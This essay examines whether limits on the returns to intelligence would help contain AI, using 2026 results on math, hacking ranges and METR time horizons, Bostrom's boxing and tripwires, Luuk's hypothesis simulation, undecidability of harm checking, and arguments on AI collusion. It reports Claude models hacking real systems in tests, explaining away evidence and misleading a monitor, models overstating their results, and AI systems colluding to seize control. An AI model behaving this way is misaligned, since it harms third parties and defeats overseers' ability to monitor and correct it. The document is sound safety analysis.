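In mathematics, AI has already solved problems that people had not. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved a 1946 conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart (The Decoder, *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning*, 2026). In October OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus (OpenAI, *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, 2026). On 2 December Anthropic posted a counterexample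 by its model Claude that settles the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question about operators on infinite-dimensional spaces (Matemáticas y sus fronteras, *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?*, 2026).

A list of successes leaves out the problems on which AI failed. First Proof, a project run by mathematicians, corrects for this by choosing ten research problems in advance. *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* (Howlett, 2026) reports that the best model solved six or seven of them in June 2026. The next round, described in First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026), used problems that mathematicians had solved but not published, gave each AI system one attempt, and had about 30 referees grade the answers without knowing who had written them. Tests like these are a better guide to AI's reliability than a list of successes, but successes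 matter more than failures for finding the ceiling. If an AI system solves a problem that mathematicians had failed to solve for 80 years, then what humans had achieved was not the limit of what was possible.

One of these results is also encouraging for human oversight, because it shows that people can sometimes quickly check an answer they could not have found themselves. By July 2026 somebody had used an AI model to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing problem in algebra. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), the mathematician Terence Tao noted that the counterexample is extremely quick to verify and that brute force would have been highly unlikely to find it.

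Hacking matters more directly to safety because it is one way a system could escape containment. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported that both OpenAI models had compromised its most difficult simulated company network in every run they completed. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never done so. No model had beaten even the institute's small, weakly defended test network until Claude Mythos Preview did in April 2026.

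The conditions favoured the attackers. The institute had turned off the models' safeguards, nobody was actively defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more access at the start than intended. The result therefore doesn't show whether attackers would beat alert defenders with equally good AI systems, which is what determines the danger level. It does show that the ceiling for attacks on an undefended network is at least as high as this test can measure. A model that always succeeds may be capable of more, but the test can't show how much more. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168, so an attacker who was free to keep trying could afford many attempts.

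The research organisation METR measures AI progress by a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do the software tasks that the model completes half the time. Its report *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly...* (2026) puts the longest time horizon at about an hour in March 2025 and says that public models now reach up to 27 hours. That is nearly five doublings in twenty months, or one about every 4.2 months. The comparison is rough because the recent figure comes from newer and harder tasks. METR's own estimate of the current pace is faster, at one doubling every 3.6 months.

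The logistic curve gives a rough lower bound on the plateau. At a quarter of the plateau, its growth rate is down by a quarter. METR sees no slowdown, so if it would notice one of that size, the plateau must be more than four times the current level, or above 108 hours. This assumes that a logistic curve is the right shape. The measurements also track progress over time, during which developers have used more and more computing power, so they do not directly show the returns to intelligence. But if this kind of work had a low ceiling, more computing power would not have kept the curve rising.

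A model that succeeds only half the time at each long task would rarely complete ten in a row, so the ability to do long tasks does not mean it can carry out plans reliably. METR also based the 27-hour figure on tasks with answers it could check, though it finds that models are improving at work that is harder to score too.

### Research that has to wait for tests

AI has done much worse at inventing new methods by experiment. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI asked two models to invent an AI training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. Each could spend thousands of dollars on experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both wrote reports that overstated their results. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they had already been exposed to the method.

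A ceiling cannot explain this result, because people had already found the better method. The models were worse than the researchers at this task. It is still unknown whether a future model would stop at the researchers' level or go far beyond it, as it was for mathematics a few years ago.

The best evidence of a limit outside the AI systems themselves is a survey of 637 scientists in the United States and Britain, reported by Codreanu and colleagues in *AI in Science: Early Insights* (2026). The scientists said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. But about 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25% said it had shrunk. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that as some stages of research get easier, the bottleneck moves to later ones, such as testing and checking.

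Suppose a laboratory can test ten hypotheses a month and one in ten turns out to be right. An AI system that suggests a hundred more hypotheses of the same quality only lengthens the backlog. A system that is better at choosing which ones to test could raise the success rate, but even if every choice were right, the laboratory would make ten discoveries a month instead of one. Intelligence can therefore bring at most a tenfold gain, and to go further the laboratory needs more equipment, more staff or a faster test.

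That is a ceiling on returns, and it would slow down an AI system trying to develop a new weapon as much as one looking for a cure. But it is not fixed, because such constraints loosen over time, as Amodei points out. The survey also relies on what scientists remember and believe about their own work, and a growing backlog may partly mean that ideas have become easier to come up with.

So far, the evidence for a ceiling is strongest where AI has to wait for physical processes, and weakest in mathematics and software, including hacking. The evidence is still inconclusive in the two domains that Narayanan and Kapoor chose for their prediction.

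| Domain | Evidence | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting events a few months ahead | The ten best bots came within 0.26 points of ten professionals | AI has reached roughly the level of human teams; it may stop there or go on rising |
| Changing political opinions | Tenfold larger models added about 1.6 points; special training added more | Low returns to size, but no plateau yet |
| Persuading people to act against their interest | Tests with small stakes, such as a £20 bonus | Almost nothing either way |
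| Mathematics | AI settled problems that had been open for decades | The ceiling is above what people had achieved |
| Breaking into computer networks | Two models succeeded in every completed run, with nobody defending | No ceiling in sight for attacks; the contest with defenders is untested |
| Long software tasks | Time horizons rose from about 1 hour to 27 in twenty months | No sign of levelling off |
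| Inventing training methods | Two models achieved 15% and 2% of a human method's gain | AI was still below human level, so the ceiling is untested |
| Experimental science | More scientists reported growing backlogs than shrinking ones | Testing capacity limits the returns, until people or AI systems expand it |

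## Would a ceiling make containment work?

Containment has to work regardless of what the system wants. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom explained why it may fail when the system is far more intelligent than the people containing it. The reading-group notes *Superintelligence 13* list the methods he considered. Boxing cuts the system off from the world except through a few approved channels. Stunting restricts its faculties or its information. Tripwires are tests that shut the system down if it crosses some boundary, and the system may not know about them.

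A contained AI must be able to communicate to be useful, but it may use that channel to persuade somebody to help it. In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) studied an "oracle", an AI that acts on the world only by answering questions. They found that even with this channel, one of the narrowest that is still useful, the AI was hard to make safe.

Withholding information looks more promising, but Bostrom thought it unreliable because a superintelligence might infer a great deal from very little evidence, or from reasoning alone. Even if engineers removed every chemistry textbook from its training data, it might still work out the chemistry. If they instead restrict the system's faculties until it is too weak to be dangerous, it may also be too weak to be useful, and then somebody else will be tempted to build a stronger one.

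How serious these problems are depends partly on the returns to intelligence. Some facts can't be inferred, however intelligent the system is. Suppose engineers lock a door with a random 20-digit code that the system has no way to read. Every code is equally likely, so a superintelligence would guess no better than a child, and at one guess a second either would need more than a trillion years on average. But if an engineer chose the code, a clever system might guess it from his habits, and even a random code doesn't help if the system can open the door another way.

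A ceiling on persuasion would make it easier to contain a system that communicates with people. Suppose three officials must independently approve a request. A system that can persuade one official in ten would get all three approvals 0.1% of the time. A system that can persuade nine in ten would get them 73% of the time, so requiring three approvals would not be much safer than requiring one.

Benthall (2017) used a mathematical model of a reasoning agent in *Don't Fear the Reaper* to argue that important limits exist on how far an agent can improve its predictions by modifying itself. A critic in an online discussion of the same name agreed that prediction must eventually stop improving without new data, but saw no sign that this would happen early. The critic also thought that strictly limiting access to data would probably slow an intelligence explosion. Benthall and the critic disagree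 about how much a very intelligent system could extract from the data it already has, and the value of withholding further data depends on that amount.

### A model of intelligence, knowledge and control

Hendrik Luuk, a researcher at the drug company Pfizer, tries to work out what containment could achieve in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*. He divides an agent's impact on the world into three parts:

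impact = IKC + KC + C

I is intelligence, K is relevant knowledge that the agent can act on, and C is control, meaning the actions that its permissions, tools and physical access allow. Each runs from 0 to 1. The first term covers what the agent achieves by discovering something new, which requires all three. The second covers known procedures, which an agent that isn't very intelligent can follow if it has the instructions and the access. The last covers what an agent can do through power alone. For example, a dictator who understands little about economics can still ruin an economy.

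When intelligence, knowledge and control are all 1, impact is 3. Halving intelligence alone reduces impact to 2.5, halving knowledge alone to 2, and halving control alone to 1.5. Control has the largest effect because it appears in every term of the formula, so this result isn't evidence that control matters most. Luuk calls the formula an accounting device, not a quantitative law.

The formula also doesn't cover how an agent gains control, although the usual fear is that an intelligent system would take control that nobody gave it. Luuk addresses this with a chain of conditions for a fast catastrophe, which he defines as one that takes between minutes and a couple of weeks. A superintelligent agent must already have the knowledge it needs or get it quickly, turn that knowledge into control quickly, and use the control to do harm. If any step takes months, the catastrophe is not fast. His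 argument doesn't cover slower disasters or accidents.

### How much faster is a more intelligent agent?

To quantify the chain, Luuk simulated agents that make discoveries by testing hypotheses. There are 100 real hypotheses, and most scenarios also include many useless ones. Some hypotheses become testable only after the agent has confirmed others, much as nobody could test a theory of genes before knowing about cells. Every test takes the same amount of time, whichever agent runs it, unless there is a chokepoint.

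Intelligence in the simulation is a single number, *b*. With probability *b* the agent picks the best hypothesis available, and otherwise it picks one at random. If a share *r* of the hypotheses is productive, then

chance of a productive pick = b + (1 − b)r

The speed-up M from replacing an agent of intelligence b₀ with one of intelligence b₁ is the ratio of their chances:

M = (b₁ + (1 − b₁)r) / (b₀ + (1 − b₀)r)

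If a superintelligent agent has b₁ = 0.9, a regular agent has b₀ = 0.1, and one hypothesis in ten is productive, the superintelligent agent makes a productive pick 91% of the time and the regular agent 19% of the time. M is therefore 0.91/0.19, or 4.8. If half the hypotheses are productive, M drops to 1.7, because random guesses succeed half the time. If only one in a hundred is productive, M rises to 8.3. With these values of b, M can never exceed 0.9/0.1, or 9, however hard the problem is.

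The formula assumes that the pool of hypotheses stays the same, whereas the simulated agents use theirs up as they go. Luuk therefore ran six scenarios 100 times each and recorded how long the agents took, on average, to make every discovery open to them:

| Scenario | Regular agent's time | Superintelligent agent's time | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starts with 70% of the knowledge, no useless hypotheses | 22.0 | 12.2 | 1.8 |
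| Starts with 70%, three useless hypotheses for each real one | 97.8 | 13.1 | 7.5 |
| Digital: starts with 10%, nine useless for each real one | 90.3 | 10.5 | 8.6 |
| Digital, with ten chokepoints | 146 | 51.5 | 2.8 |
| Physical: as digital, but each test takes 100 times as long | 8,753 | 979 | 8.9 |
| Physical, with ten chokepoints | 10,093 | 1,846 | 5.5 |

The first two rows show that a large speed-up need not mean fast progress. Adding useless hypotheses raises the speed-up from 1.8 to 7.5 because the regular agent takes more than four times as long, while the superintelligent agent takes only slightly longer. The physical scenario has the largest speed-up, yet the superintelligent agent there needs over ten times as long as a regular agent doing digital work. Luuk concludes that people who expect a fast takeover through new physical technology have to explain how the necessary tests could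 be so quick.

### Why delays cost a fast agent more

Chokepoints cut the superintelligent agent's advantage in the digital scenario from 8.6 to 2.8. To see why, suppose one agent needs 10 units of time for a project and another needs 100. If both also have to wait 200 units for approvals, they take 210 and 300 units, and the ratio between them falls from 10 to 1.4. The faster agent's speed doesn't shorten the wait, which now makes up almost all of its total time.

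The same thing happens in the simulation, where each digital chokepoint makes one important test take 20 times as long. The chokepoints add about 41 units to the superintelligent agent's time and 56 to the regular agent's, but they slow the superintelligent agent by a factor of 4.9 and the regular agent by only 1.6.

A smaller ratio does not by itself make anyone safer. In the simple example, the fast agent finishes 90 units ahead of the slow one with or without the approvals. The approvals do give people 200 more units to notice that something is wrong and stop it, but if nobody is looking, the delay only postpones the harm. Even with the chokepoints in the simulation, the superintelligent agent finishes in 51.5 units, well ahead of a regular agent that faces no chokepoints.

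The simulations give less support to withholding knowledge. Luuk says that agents, even superintelligent ones, take longer when they start with less knowledge, but the table does not support this for digital work. The superintelligent agent finished in 10.5 units when it started with 10% of the knowledge, sooner than when it started with 70%. Those scenarios differ in other ways, so the comparison does not show that starting with less knowledge helps. Luuk reports a more direct comparison in which agents with less initial knowledge did take longer, but he gives no figures for it, and the agents ended up at different levels of achievement.

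A better argument for withholding knowledge comes from the history of science. Luuk suggests that Archimedes was probably as brilliant as Einstein but could not have discovered relativity without centuries of mathematics and measurements that did not yet exist. Even when reasoning produces a correct prediction, experiments are still needed to confirm it. Physicists predicted the Higgs boson in 1964 and detected it only in 2012. This helps containment only if the dangerous knowledge really is missing, because a system that can find it in a library does not have to wait for its discovery.

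### What the model takes for granted

The ceiling in this model is partly an assumption. Luuk defines I = 1 as the level beyond which more intelligence makes no material difference. In the simulation, *b* is a probability, so it cannot exceed 1, and raising it from 0.9 to 1 can multiply the chance of a productive pick by at most 1/0.9, or about 1.11. Luuk's tiny gains at the top of the scale are therefore close to what the arithmetic guarantees. They are very little evidence of where more intelligence would stop helping a real system.

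A more important assumption is that intelligence cannot shorten a test. In the physical scenario without chokepoints, an agent that always picks the best hypothesis needs 902 units, only 8% less than the superintelligent agent's 979. But an agent that invented an instrument to run each test in half the time could save nearly half. Luuk calls the fixed test time his model's strongest structural commitment and accepts that better instruments could make later tests much faster. He replies that building and checking the new instrument takes time too. That is true, but intelligence could still shorten the wait, as Amodei expects.

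Luuk acknowledges that digital routes to disaster largely avoid the bottleneck. An attacker with the right credentials can transfer money or reconfigure a cloud service before anyone reacts. He proposes putting "physics in the loop", for instance by requiring a physical key or a second person's approval for the most dangerous actions.

Such a gate works only if the agent cannot get around it. Luuk concedes that containment would be futile if, as some people believe, every sufficiently complex system contains a flaw that leads to full control and a superintelligence would find it. But he points out that the agent also needs the access to exploit the flaw and has to act before the defenders do. His simulation cannot test this because it has no defenders, and its agents always wait at a chokepoint. The December 2026 network tests, in which two models succeeded in every completed run, suggest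 that finding flaws is not much of an obstacle when nobody is defending.

The model also omits races between companies. In the digital scenario, a superintelligent agent would finish in about a fifth of the time if its company removed the chokepoints. Luuk expects this kind of commercial pressure to erode approval gates. A ceiling would help a little, since a careful company could still catch up. But containment has to hold at every company whose system is above the danger level. If there are twenty such companies, and each has a 95% chance of containing its system, the chance that all of them succeed is 36%. The AI Futures Project and the notes on Bostrom's chapter both treat capability control as a way to gain time.

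Luuk's figures also fit poorly with his title. Adding chokepoints to the digital scenario raises the superintelligent agent's time from 10.5 units to 51.5, but using a regular agent instead raises it to 90.3, so limiting intelligence adds more delay than chokepoints do. Luuk answers that if AI systems improve very fast, nobody will be able to reduce a running system's intelligence in time, and if they improve slowly, there will be time for limits on knowledge and control to work. He adds that companies want more capable systems, and that a weaker system can still do harm if it has enough access. These are good reasons not to rely on limiting intelligence alone, but they don't justify leaving it out, since the longest digital time in the table, 146 units, is for a regular agent behind chokepoints.

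### Limits on the overseers

Limits on what intelligence can do also apply to overseers. In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (2021), Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues proved that no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary program will cause harm. Their proof relies on the halting problem, which is the problem of deciding whether a given program will eventually stop or run forever. Alan Turing showed in the 1930s that no procedure can solve this problem for every program.

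Suppose we had a perfect harm checker, an algorithm that could correctly determine whether running any program on a given input would hurt people. For any program P that runs in isolation and cannot hurt anyone, we could write a new program that runs P and then does something harmful if P stops. The new program would cause harm exactly when P stops, so we could use the checker to determine whether P stops. Since this would work for every such P, the checker would solve the halting problem. No algorithm can do that, so a perfect harm checker cannot exist.

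Alfonseca and colleagues get from this proof to the claim in their title by assuming that a superintelligence could run any program and would take the state of the world as its input. A perfect containment procedure would then have to handle every program, including those that defeat the checker.

The proof does not depend on how intelligent the program is. The harmful program could be as simple as a kitchen timer attached to a bomb. A ceiling on the returns to intelligence would therefore not remove the problem, and a more intelligent overseer could not solve it either. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, traces the core of the argument to a theorem that Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1953. Rice showed that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether what it computes has a given property, unless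 all programs have that property or none do. Researchers still apply his theorem to AI, as in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026).

The theorem rules out a checker that is right about every program, but engineers only need to check the programs they intend to run. As CSER points out, no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but people can still prove Pythagoras' theorem. Similarly, some programs are entirely predictable, such as one that prints "I am not dangerous" and stops.

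A checker can also approve only the programs it can prove harmless. It will then never approve a harmful program, but it will reject some harmless ones. The theorem guarantees some mistakes, but they can all be false alarms. An overseer who can tolerate many false alarms may be quite safe, though the system will be less useful.

Research on busy beavers shows how much people can prove without a general procedure. A busy beaver is a very simple program that does at least as much before stopping as any other program of its size that eventually stops. No procedure can identify busy beavers of every size. Alfonseca and colleagues used them to illustrate how hard containment would be, noting that nobody had been able to analyze about 40 programs of size five. Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues (2025), in *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value*, then settled size five by sorting 181,385,789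 programs into those that stop and those that never do, and a computer checked the proof. General methods handled all but 13 programs, which needed individual proofs. One of the 13 runs for more than 10⁵¹ steps before it enters an endless loop, so nobody could have discovered the loop by watching it run.

The result is encouraging because people solved every case for programs of this size, even though the problem has no general solution. But these programs are tiny compared with any AI system, and Blanchard and colleagues believe that some programs just one size larger are mathematically hard to settle. Proving things about a large AI system after training could be far harder still.

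It may be easier to build a system that people can check from the start. In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) propose assembling AI systems from a finite set of operations already proved to be aligned. They would also require every system to stop after a finite number of steps. A time limit helps because the halting problem concerns programs that may run forever. Anyone can find out whether a program stops within a million steps by running it for a million steps.

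Alfonseca and colleagues doubt that restrictions like these would suit a superintelligence, because people would want to use it for open-ended problems such as epidemics and poverty. CSER replies that these problems do not require a system that runs arbitrary programs. CSER is right about what the theorem rules out, but the restrictions would make some systems less useful. AI agents that write and run their own code are valuable because they can run almost anything.

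Overseers who understood a system's code perfectly would still face the harder problem of predicting its effects. In the proof, harm is an explicit instruction in the program, but in reality it depends on what happens after the program acts. An overseer judging whether an action will hurt anyone next year faces the same chaos and irreducible error as an AI system planning that far ahead. Low ceilings on prediction would therefore also hamper overseers who approve each action according to its likely consequences. A rule that blocks every outgoing connection does not require such a forecast. It only requires engineers to build the box correctly, which should be much easier than understanding the system inside.

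### When the box is open

The people who build containment sometimes make mistakes. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic describes four incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computer systems during tests of the models' hacking skills. The models were told that they had no internet access and had to find a hidden piece of information on a practice target, but a configuration mistake had left the test environments connected to the internet. The models were also running without the safeguards against hacking in Anthropic's released products, which is normal in such tests.

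The models did not need to outwit anyone to escape containment, because it was already open. A ceiling on intelligence would have helped only if it were low enough to stop them from breaking into the other systems once they were online. Those models date from 2026, and their successors are already better at hacking.

The failures were rare. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 records of tests in which it believed a model could have reached the internet, and found three incidents involving six runs, or one run in 23,500. A safety team that tested its containment a few hundred times would probably never see such a failure, but a million runs at the same rate would produce about 43. The rate could be quite different in ordinary use, where models have other instructions and more safeguards.

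The runs in the four incidents lasted between about 10 and 34 hours. The fourth incident happened in January 2026, but Anthropic didn't discover it until August, after its first search had missed it. Delays at chokepoints are supposed to give people time to react, but an extra week would not have helped here if nobody looked until seven months later.

Other layers of defence failed as well. The models saw evidence that they were attacking real systems, and several explained it away or carried on regardless. One stopped when it realised that its target was real, but when Anthropic reran that moment, the model usually continued the attack. Anthropic also tested a newer kind of monitor, which reads a model's reasoning after the event, on the three incidents it had studied in depth. The monitor would have missed the most serious one, because the model's insistence that it was in a simulation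 convinced the monitor too. Anthropic found no sign that any of the models had tried to hide what they were doing, so a model can mislead a monitor without trying to. A ceiling on persuasion would have to be very low to prevent that.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) also contains some good news for containment. Anthropic believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the tests had been isolated from the internet as planned, and its new monitors that block actions as they happen reliably catch this behaviour. Ordinary barriers would probably have been enough for these models, but they are not always enough. The paper mentions that OpenAI had disclosed a few days earlier that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment.

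People sometimes give a contained AI model access to the outside world on purpose. The UK AI Security Institute reported in August 2026 that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during one of its tests. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the testers had deliberately given the model internet access. Companies also grant access when they want an AI agent to book travel or fix software, so deliberate access is likely to be far more common than accidental access.

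A low enough ceiling could prevent the kind of breakout that OpenAI disclosed, because there might then be no system able to break a well-built box. It would not help if somebody had left the box open. Engineers can guard against that by trying to reach the internet from inside the box before each run, which doesn't require knowing how intelligent the system is.

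## Would many AI systems keep one another in check?

If an AI system escapes containment at one company, systems elsewhere might still stop it, provided it is not much more capable than they are. A ceiling on the returns to intelligence makes such a large gap less likely, because other systems can catch up once the leader's capabilities stop growing.

Suppose that capability follows a logistic curve, the S-shaped curve introduced earlier, with a plateau at 100:

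A(t) = 100/(1 + 99e^(−t))

The leader starts with a capability of 1, and a follower on the same curve is one time unit behind. Capability at first grows by a factor of e, or about 2.7, per time unit, and without a ceiling it would continue to grow at that rate.

| Leader's capability | Follower's, with a ceiling at 100 | Follower's, without a ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 10 | 3.9 | 3.7 |
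| 50 | 27 | 18 |
| 90 | 77 | 33 |
| 99 | 97 | 36 |
| 1,000 | out of reach | 368 |

Without a ceiling, the leader always has 2.7 times the follower's capability, so the gap in points keeps growing. If there is a ceiling, the leader's advantage shrinks from 23 points at the midpoint to about 2 points near the top.

The period before that is dangerous, though. The gap peaks at 24.5 points, when the leader is at 62 and the follower at 38, and it stays above 10 points for about four time units. If capability initially doubled every 3.6 months, the pace METR reports for time horizons, one unit would last about five months, and the leader would be more than 10 points ahead for nearly two years. The leader would also reach every level five months before the follower. If the danger level were 50, the leader would be the only system above it for five months and could use that time to stop others from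 catching up.

In *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), Marcus Hutter, the computer scientist who devised AIXI, imagines a society of competing software agents with ever more computing power. He expects competition to push them towards the upper bound on intelligence, where they could differ only in speed and the information they have. But he warns that among agents close to the bound, a tiny advantage might decide which survive or hold power.

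He may be right about tasks that a single mistake would ruin, like the earlier plan. If the curve measures reliability per step, a leader at 99% completes a 100-step plan 37% of the time, and a follower at 97.3% only 7%. When the leader reaches 99.99% per step, it completes the plan 99% of the time and the follower 97%. By then the follower has caught up on plans of that length, though not on much longer ones.

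### Equal skill, unequal numbers

*Introducing Intelligence Age* (Ball, 2026), a post on OpenAI's blog, calls for a balance of power in which "no single actor, or small set of actors, can dominate the rest". Ball is giving his own views, not OpenAI's, and he is mainly concerned with people losing power to governments and companies. But the same standard makes sense for AI systems, and equal intelligence is not enough to meet it.

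The systems would also need comparable computing power and other resources, as well as different aims, and they would have to refrain from colluding. The balance would also require that attack not be much easier than defence. It would benefit people only if the systems had a reason to protect them.

Equally intelligent systems can still be unequal, most clearly in computing power. Genewein and colleagues estimate that "effective compute", which combines better chips, higher spending and more efficient algorithms, grows about tenfold a year. At that rate, a developer one year behind has a tenth as much. Once both developers' systems reach a ceiling on skill, the one with more compute can still run more copies. If one copy has a 5% chance of finding a serious flaw in a rival's defences in a week, ten independent copies have a 40% chance of finding at least one, and a hundred have a 99.4% chance.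 Growth in computing power should eventually slow too, which would help developers who are behind, but a company with more money could run more copies indefinitely.

Weaker systems could join forces against a stronger one. If the leader has 40% of the computing power and three others have 20% each, the three together outweigh it. But the leader and any one of the others outweigh the remaining two, and all four could combine against people. The systems therefore have to be good at cooperating against the strongest of them without cooperating against humans, who may be weaker than any of them. Making AI systems bad at cooperation would stop them from combining against people, but it would also stop the weaker systems from restraining the strongest.

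To keep one another in check, the systems also have to differ in how they fail. If five monitors each miss 20% of attacks and their mistakes are independent, all five will miss a given attack only 0.03% of the time. If they all miss the same attacks, that figure rises to 20%. Followers that catch up by copying the leader's methods and training data may also copy its weaknesses, so catching up this way could make the systems worse at checking one another.

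AI agents can act alike without agreeing to. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) describes an experiment in which nine agents chose between two services. They could complete eight jobs if at least six of them chose one service and at least two chose the other. With all five models, agents that had the same information tended to make matching choices and leave capacity unused. Giving the agents in a group different inputs reduced the loss.

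### Could people prevent collusion?

The engineer Eric Drexler argues that people could safely use untrusted superhuman AI systems to answer questions by having the systems check one another. Some would propose solutions and others would look for flaws. The systems would have different training, different information and competing tasks, and could communicate only through a few channels. One honest critic would be enough to expose a deception. Each question could also go to a fresh copy with no memory of earlier ones, which would make it hard for the systems to build trust or punish one that exposed the others.

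The benefit of having many systems depends heavily on their diversity. Suppose each of 20 systems would leave a deception unreported 90% of the time. The deception would go unreported by all 20 only 12% of the time if they decided independently, but 90% of the time if they were copies that always made the same decision.

Yudkowsky objects that 20 systems much smarter than people would see that they could all do better by cooperating, and would find a way to do so that their designers had not thought of. They might predict one another's decisions well enough to cooperate without exchanging messages, while people could not predict theirs. They would not need to share aims. Suppose two systems with different aims both expect people to switch them off. If they seize control together and toss a coin to decide which one keeps it, each has a 50% chance of getting everything, which is better than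 being switched off.

Drexler replies that he only has to show that some arrangements prevent collusion, and that proving none can would take something like a theorem. He is right about the logic, but a company would still need good evidence that its own arrangement worked. His conditions are also easier to meet inside a laboratory than on the internet, where nobody decides which agents can communicate and many of them are copies of a few models. Ball points to a recent incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in which agents built on one another's discoveries in ways their operators had neither expected nor authorised.

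Drexler does not assume that intelligence has a limit. A ceiling would still strengthen his argument if it limited how well AI systems could predict one another or hide messages in ordinary text. It might not help much, because collusion does not always take great intelligence, as when companies run by ordinary people fix prices.

### If attack is easier than defence

A balance also becomes fragile when attacking takes fewer resources than defending. Suppose blocking an attack takes ten times as much computing power as mounting one. A system with a tenth of the defenders' computing power could then keep them fully occupied, and equally strong systems would have good reason to strike first. More systems would mean more potential attackers. This is why Ball does not want power spread as widely as possible. He says the balance is wrong if any malicious individual can easily harm thousands or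 millions of people.

Drexler proposes using AI systems to design and build defences before stronger systems arrive. The defenders could gather large physical resources first and restrict what later adversaries could obtain. He calls this "reinforcing the table and bolting it to the floor". Stronger systems' plans would then have limited effect.

Yudkowsky doubts there would be time, since somebody might build a much stronger system six months later. A ceiling would make defense easier, because defenders would know that attackers could never exceed a certain level of skill. The defenders would still have to prepare for attackers with more copies and more hardware, and finish before the first attacker reached the ceiling.

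### Why would AI systems protect people?

AI systems could balance one another and still harm people. In the eighteenth century, Russia, Prussia and Austria preserved the balance among themselves partly by dividing up Poland.

Hutter expects something similar in his society of software agents. Competition would favour agents that sought more computing resources, and only self-interest would restrain their hostility. That restraint could be strong, as it is between countries that trade because modern weapons make most wars a loss for both sides. But if the society grew by turning more matter into computers, people outside it would have to compete with it for resources, and their only option would probably be to flee.

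One way to change this would be to make peace with people profitable. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, propose giving AI systems the right to make contracts, own property and sue for damage. They begin with a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking whatever the other does, although both would be better off at peace:

| | People attack | People leave the AI system alone |
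|---|---|---|
| **AI system attacks** | 1,000 each | 5,000 for the AI system, 0 for people |
| **AI system leaves people alone** | 0 for the AI system, 5,000 for people | 3,000 each |

An agreement not to attack would not solve the problem, because after a successful attack there might be no court left to enforce it. But courts can enforce small trades, such as a new vaccine in exchange for computing time. In the model, the two sides can keep trading, and each trade gives both of them 3 points. After 1,667 trades, each side has 5,001 points, more than it could get by attacking.

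In this calculation, a distant trade is worth as much as one today. If each trade is instead worth 0.1% less than the one before, an endless series is worth only 3/0.001, or 3,000 points, and attacking remains better. Salib and Goldstein say that discounting later trades would generally just mean that more were needed, but with their numbers, cooperation can win only if the value falls by less than 0.06% per trade. An AI system that expected people to withdraw its rights soon might therefore attack anyway.

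Trust matters too, because even when both sides would gain from trade, a side that expects an attack does better by attacking, as Salib and Goldstein acknowledge. Suppose long-run trade is worth 6,000 points to each side, and p is the chance that the other side cooperates. Cooperating is worth 6,000p on average and attacking is worth 1,000 + 4,000p, so cooperating is better only if p is above 50%. If trade is worth 10,000 points, p only has to be above about 17%.

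A ceiling could help by keeping the expected losses from war high. In one of Salib and Goldstein's examples, war destroys 20% of all resources and each side has an even chance of winning the rest. Each side can expect 40% from fighting, so both prefer any peaceful split that gives them more than that. If the AI system instead had a 90% chance of winning and war destroyed only 5%, it could expect 85.5% from fighting and would want at least that much to keep the peace. Salib and Goldstein accept that rights would not restrain a system that could win with almost no losses. A low enough ceiling might prevent any single system from becoming that powerful. It would not stop many copies from acting together, which is one reason Salib and Goldstein would deny AI systems a right to reproduce.

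People would also need something to sell, and here the argument relies on comparative advantage. An AI system that could maintain its servers better than any technician might still pay a technician to do it, because it could use the time for more valuable work. But if the system were short of energy that people also needed, the energy to keep them alive might be worth more to it than their work. With many AI systems, people would also face competition, since the systems could trade with one another.

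The rights could make AI systems more dangerous by letting them buy weapons or more computing power. Salib and Goldstein would therefore forbid AI systems to improve themselves without human oversight or to invest in weapons and political influence. They also suggest that people keep some means of deterring an attack, such as an off switch that works only some of the time or a way to cripple the production of advanced chips. In their view, rights would at worst delay a conflict that was otherwise practically certain. But that near-certainty comes from the payoffs they chose. If people could control an AI system without giving it rights, letting it accumulate wealth might create a new danger.

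### Do today's agents check one another?

Experiments with current models test the simpler question of whether agents with no reason to conspire notice and correct one another's mistakes. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews et al., 2026) compared a single agent with a team of one manager and eight programmers, all running on the same Claude model. One task was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient.

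No program could meet both the safety and cost goals, so the agents had to choose between them. There were 28 cases among the 100 test patients, so even a perfect program would have had to treat 27 people at $4,000 each and discharge 73 at $500 each, for an average of $1,445 per patient. The researchers ran most versions of the experiment about 30 times with each of five models.

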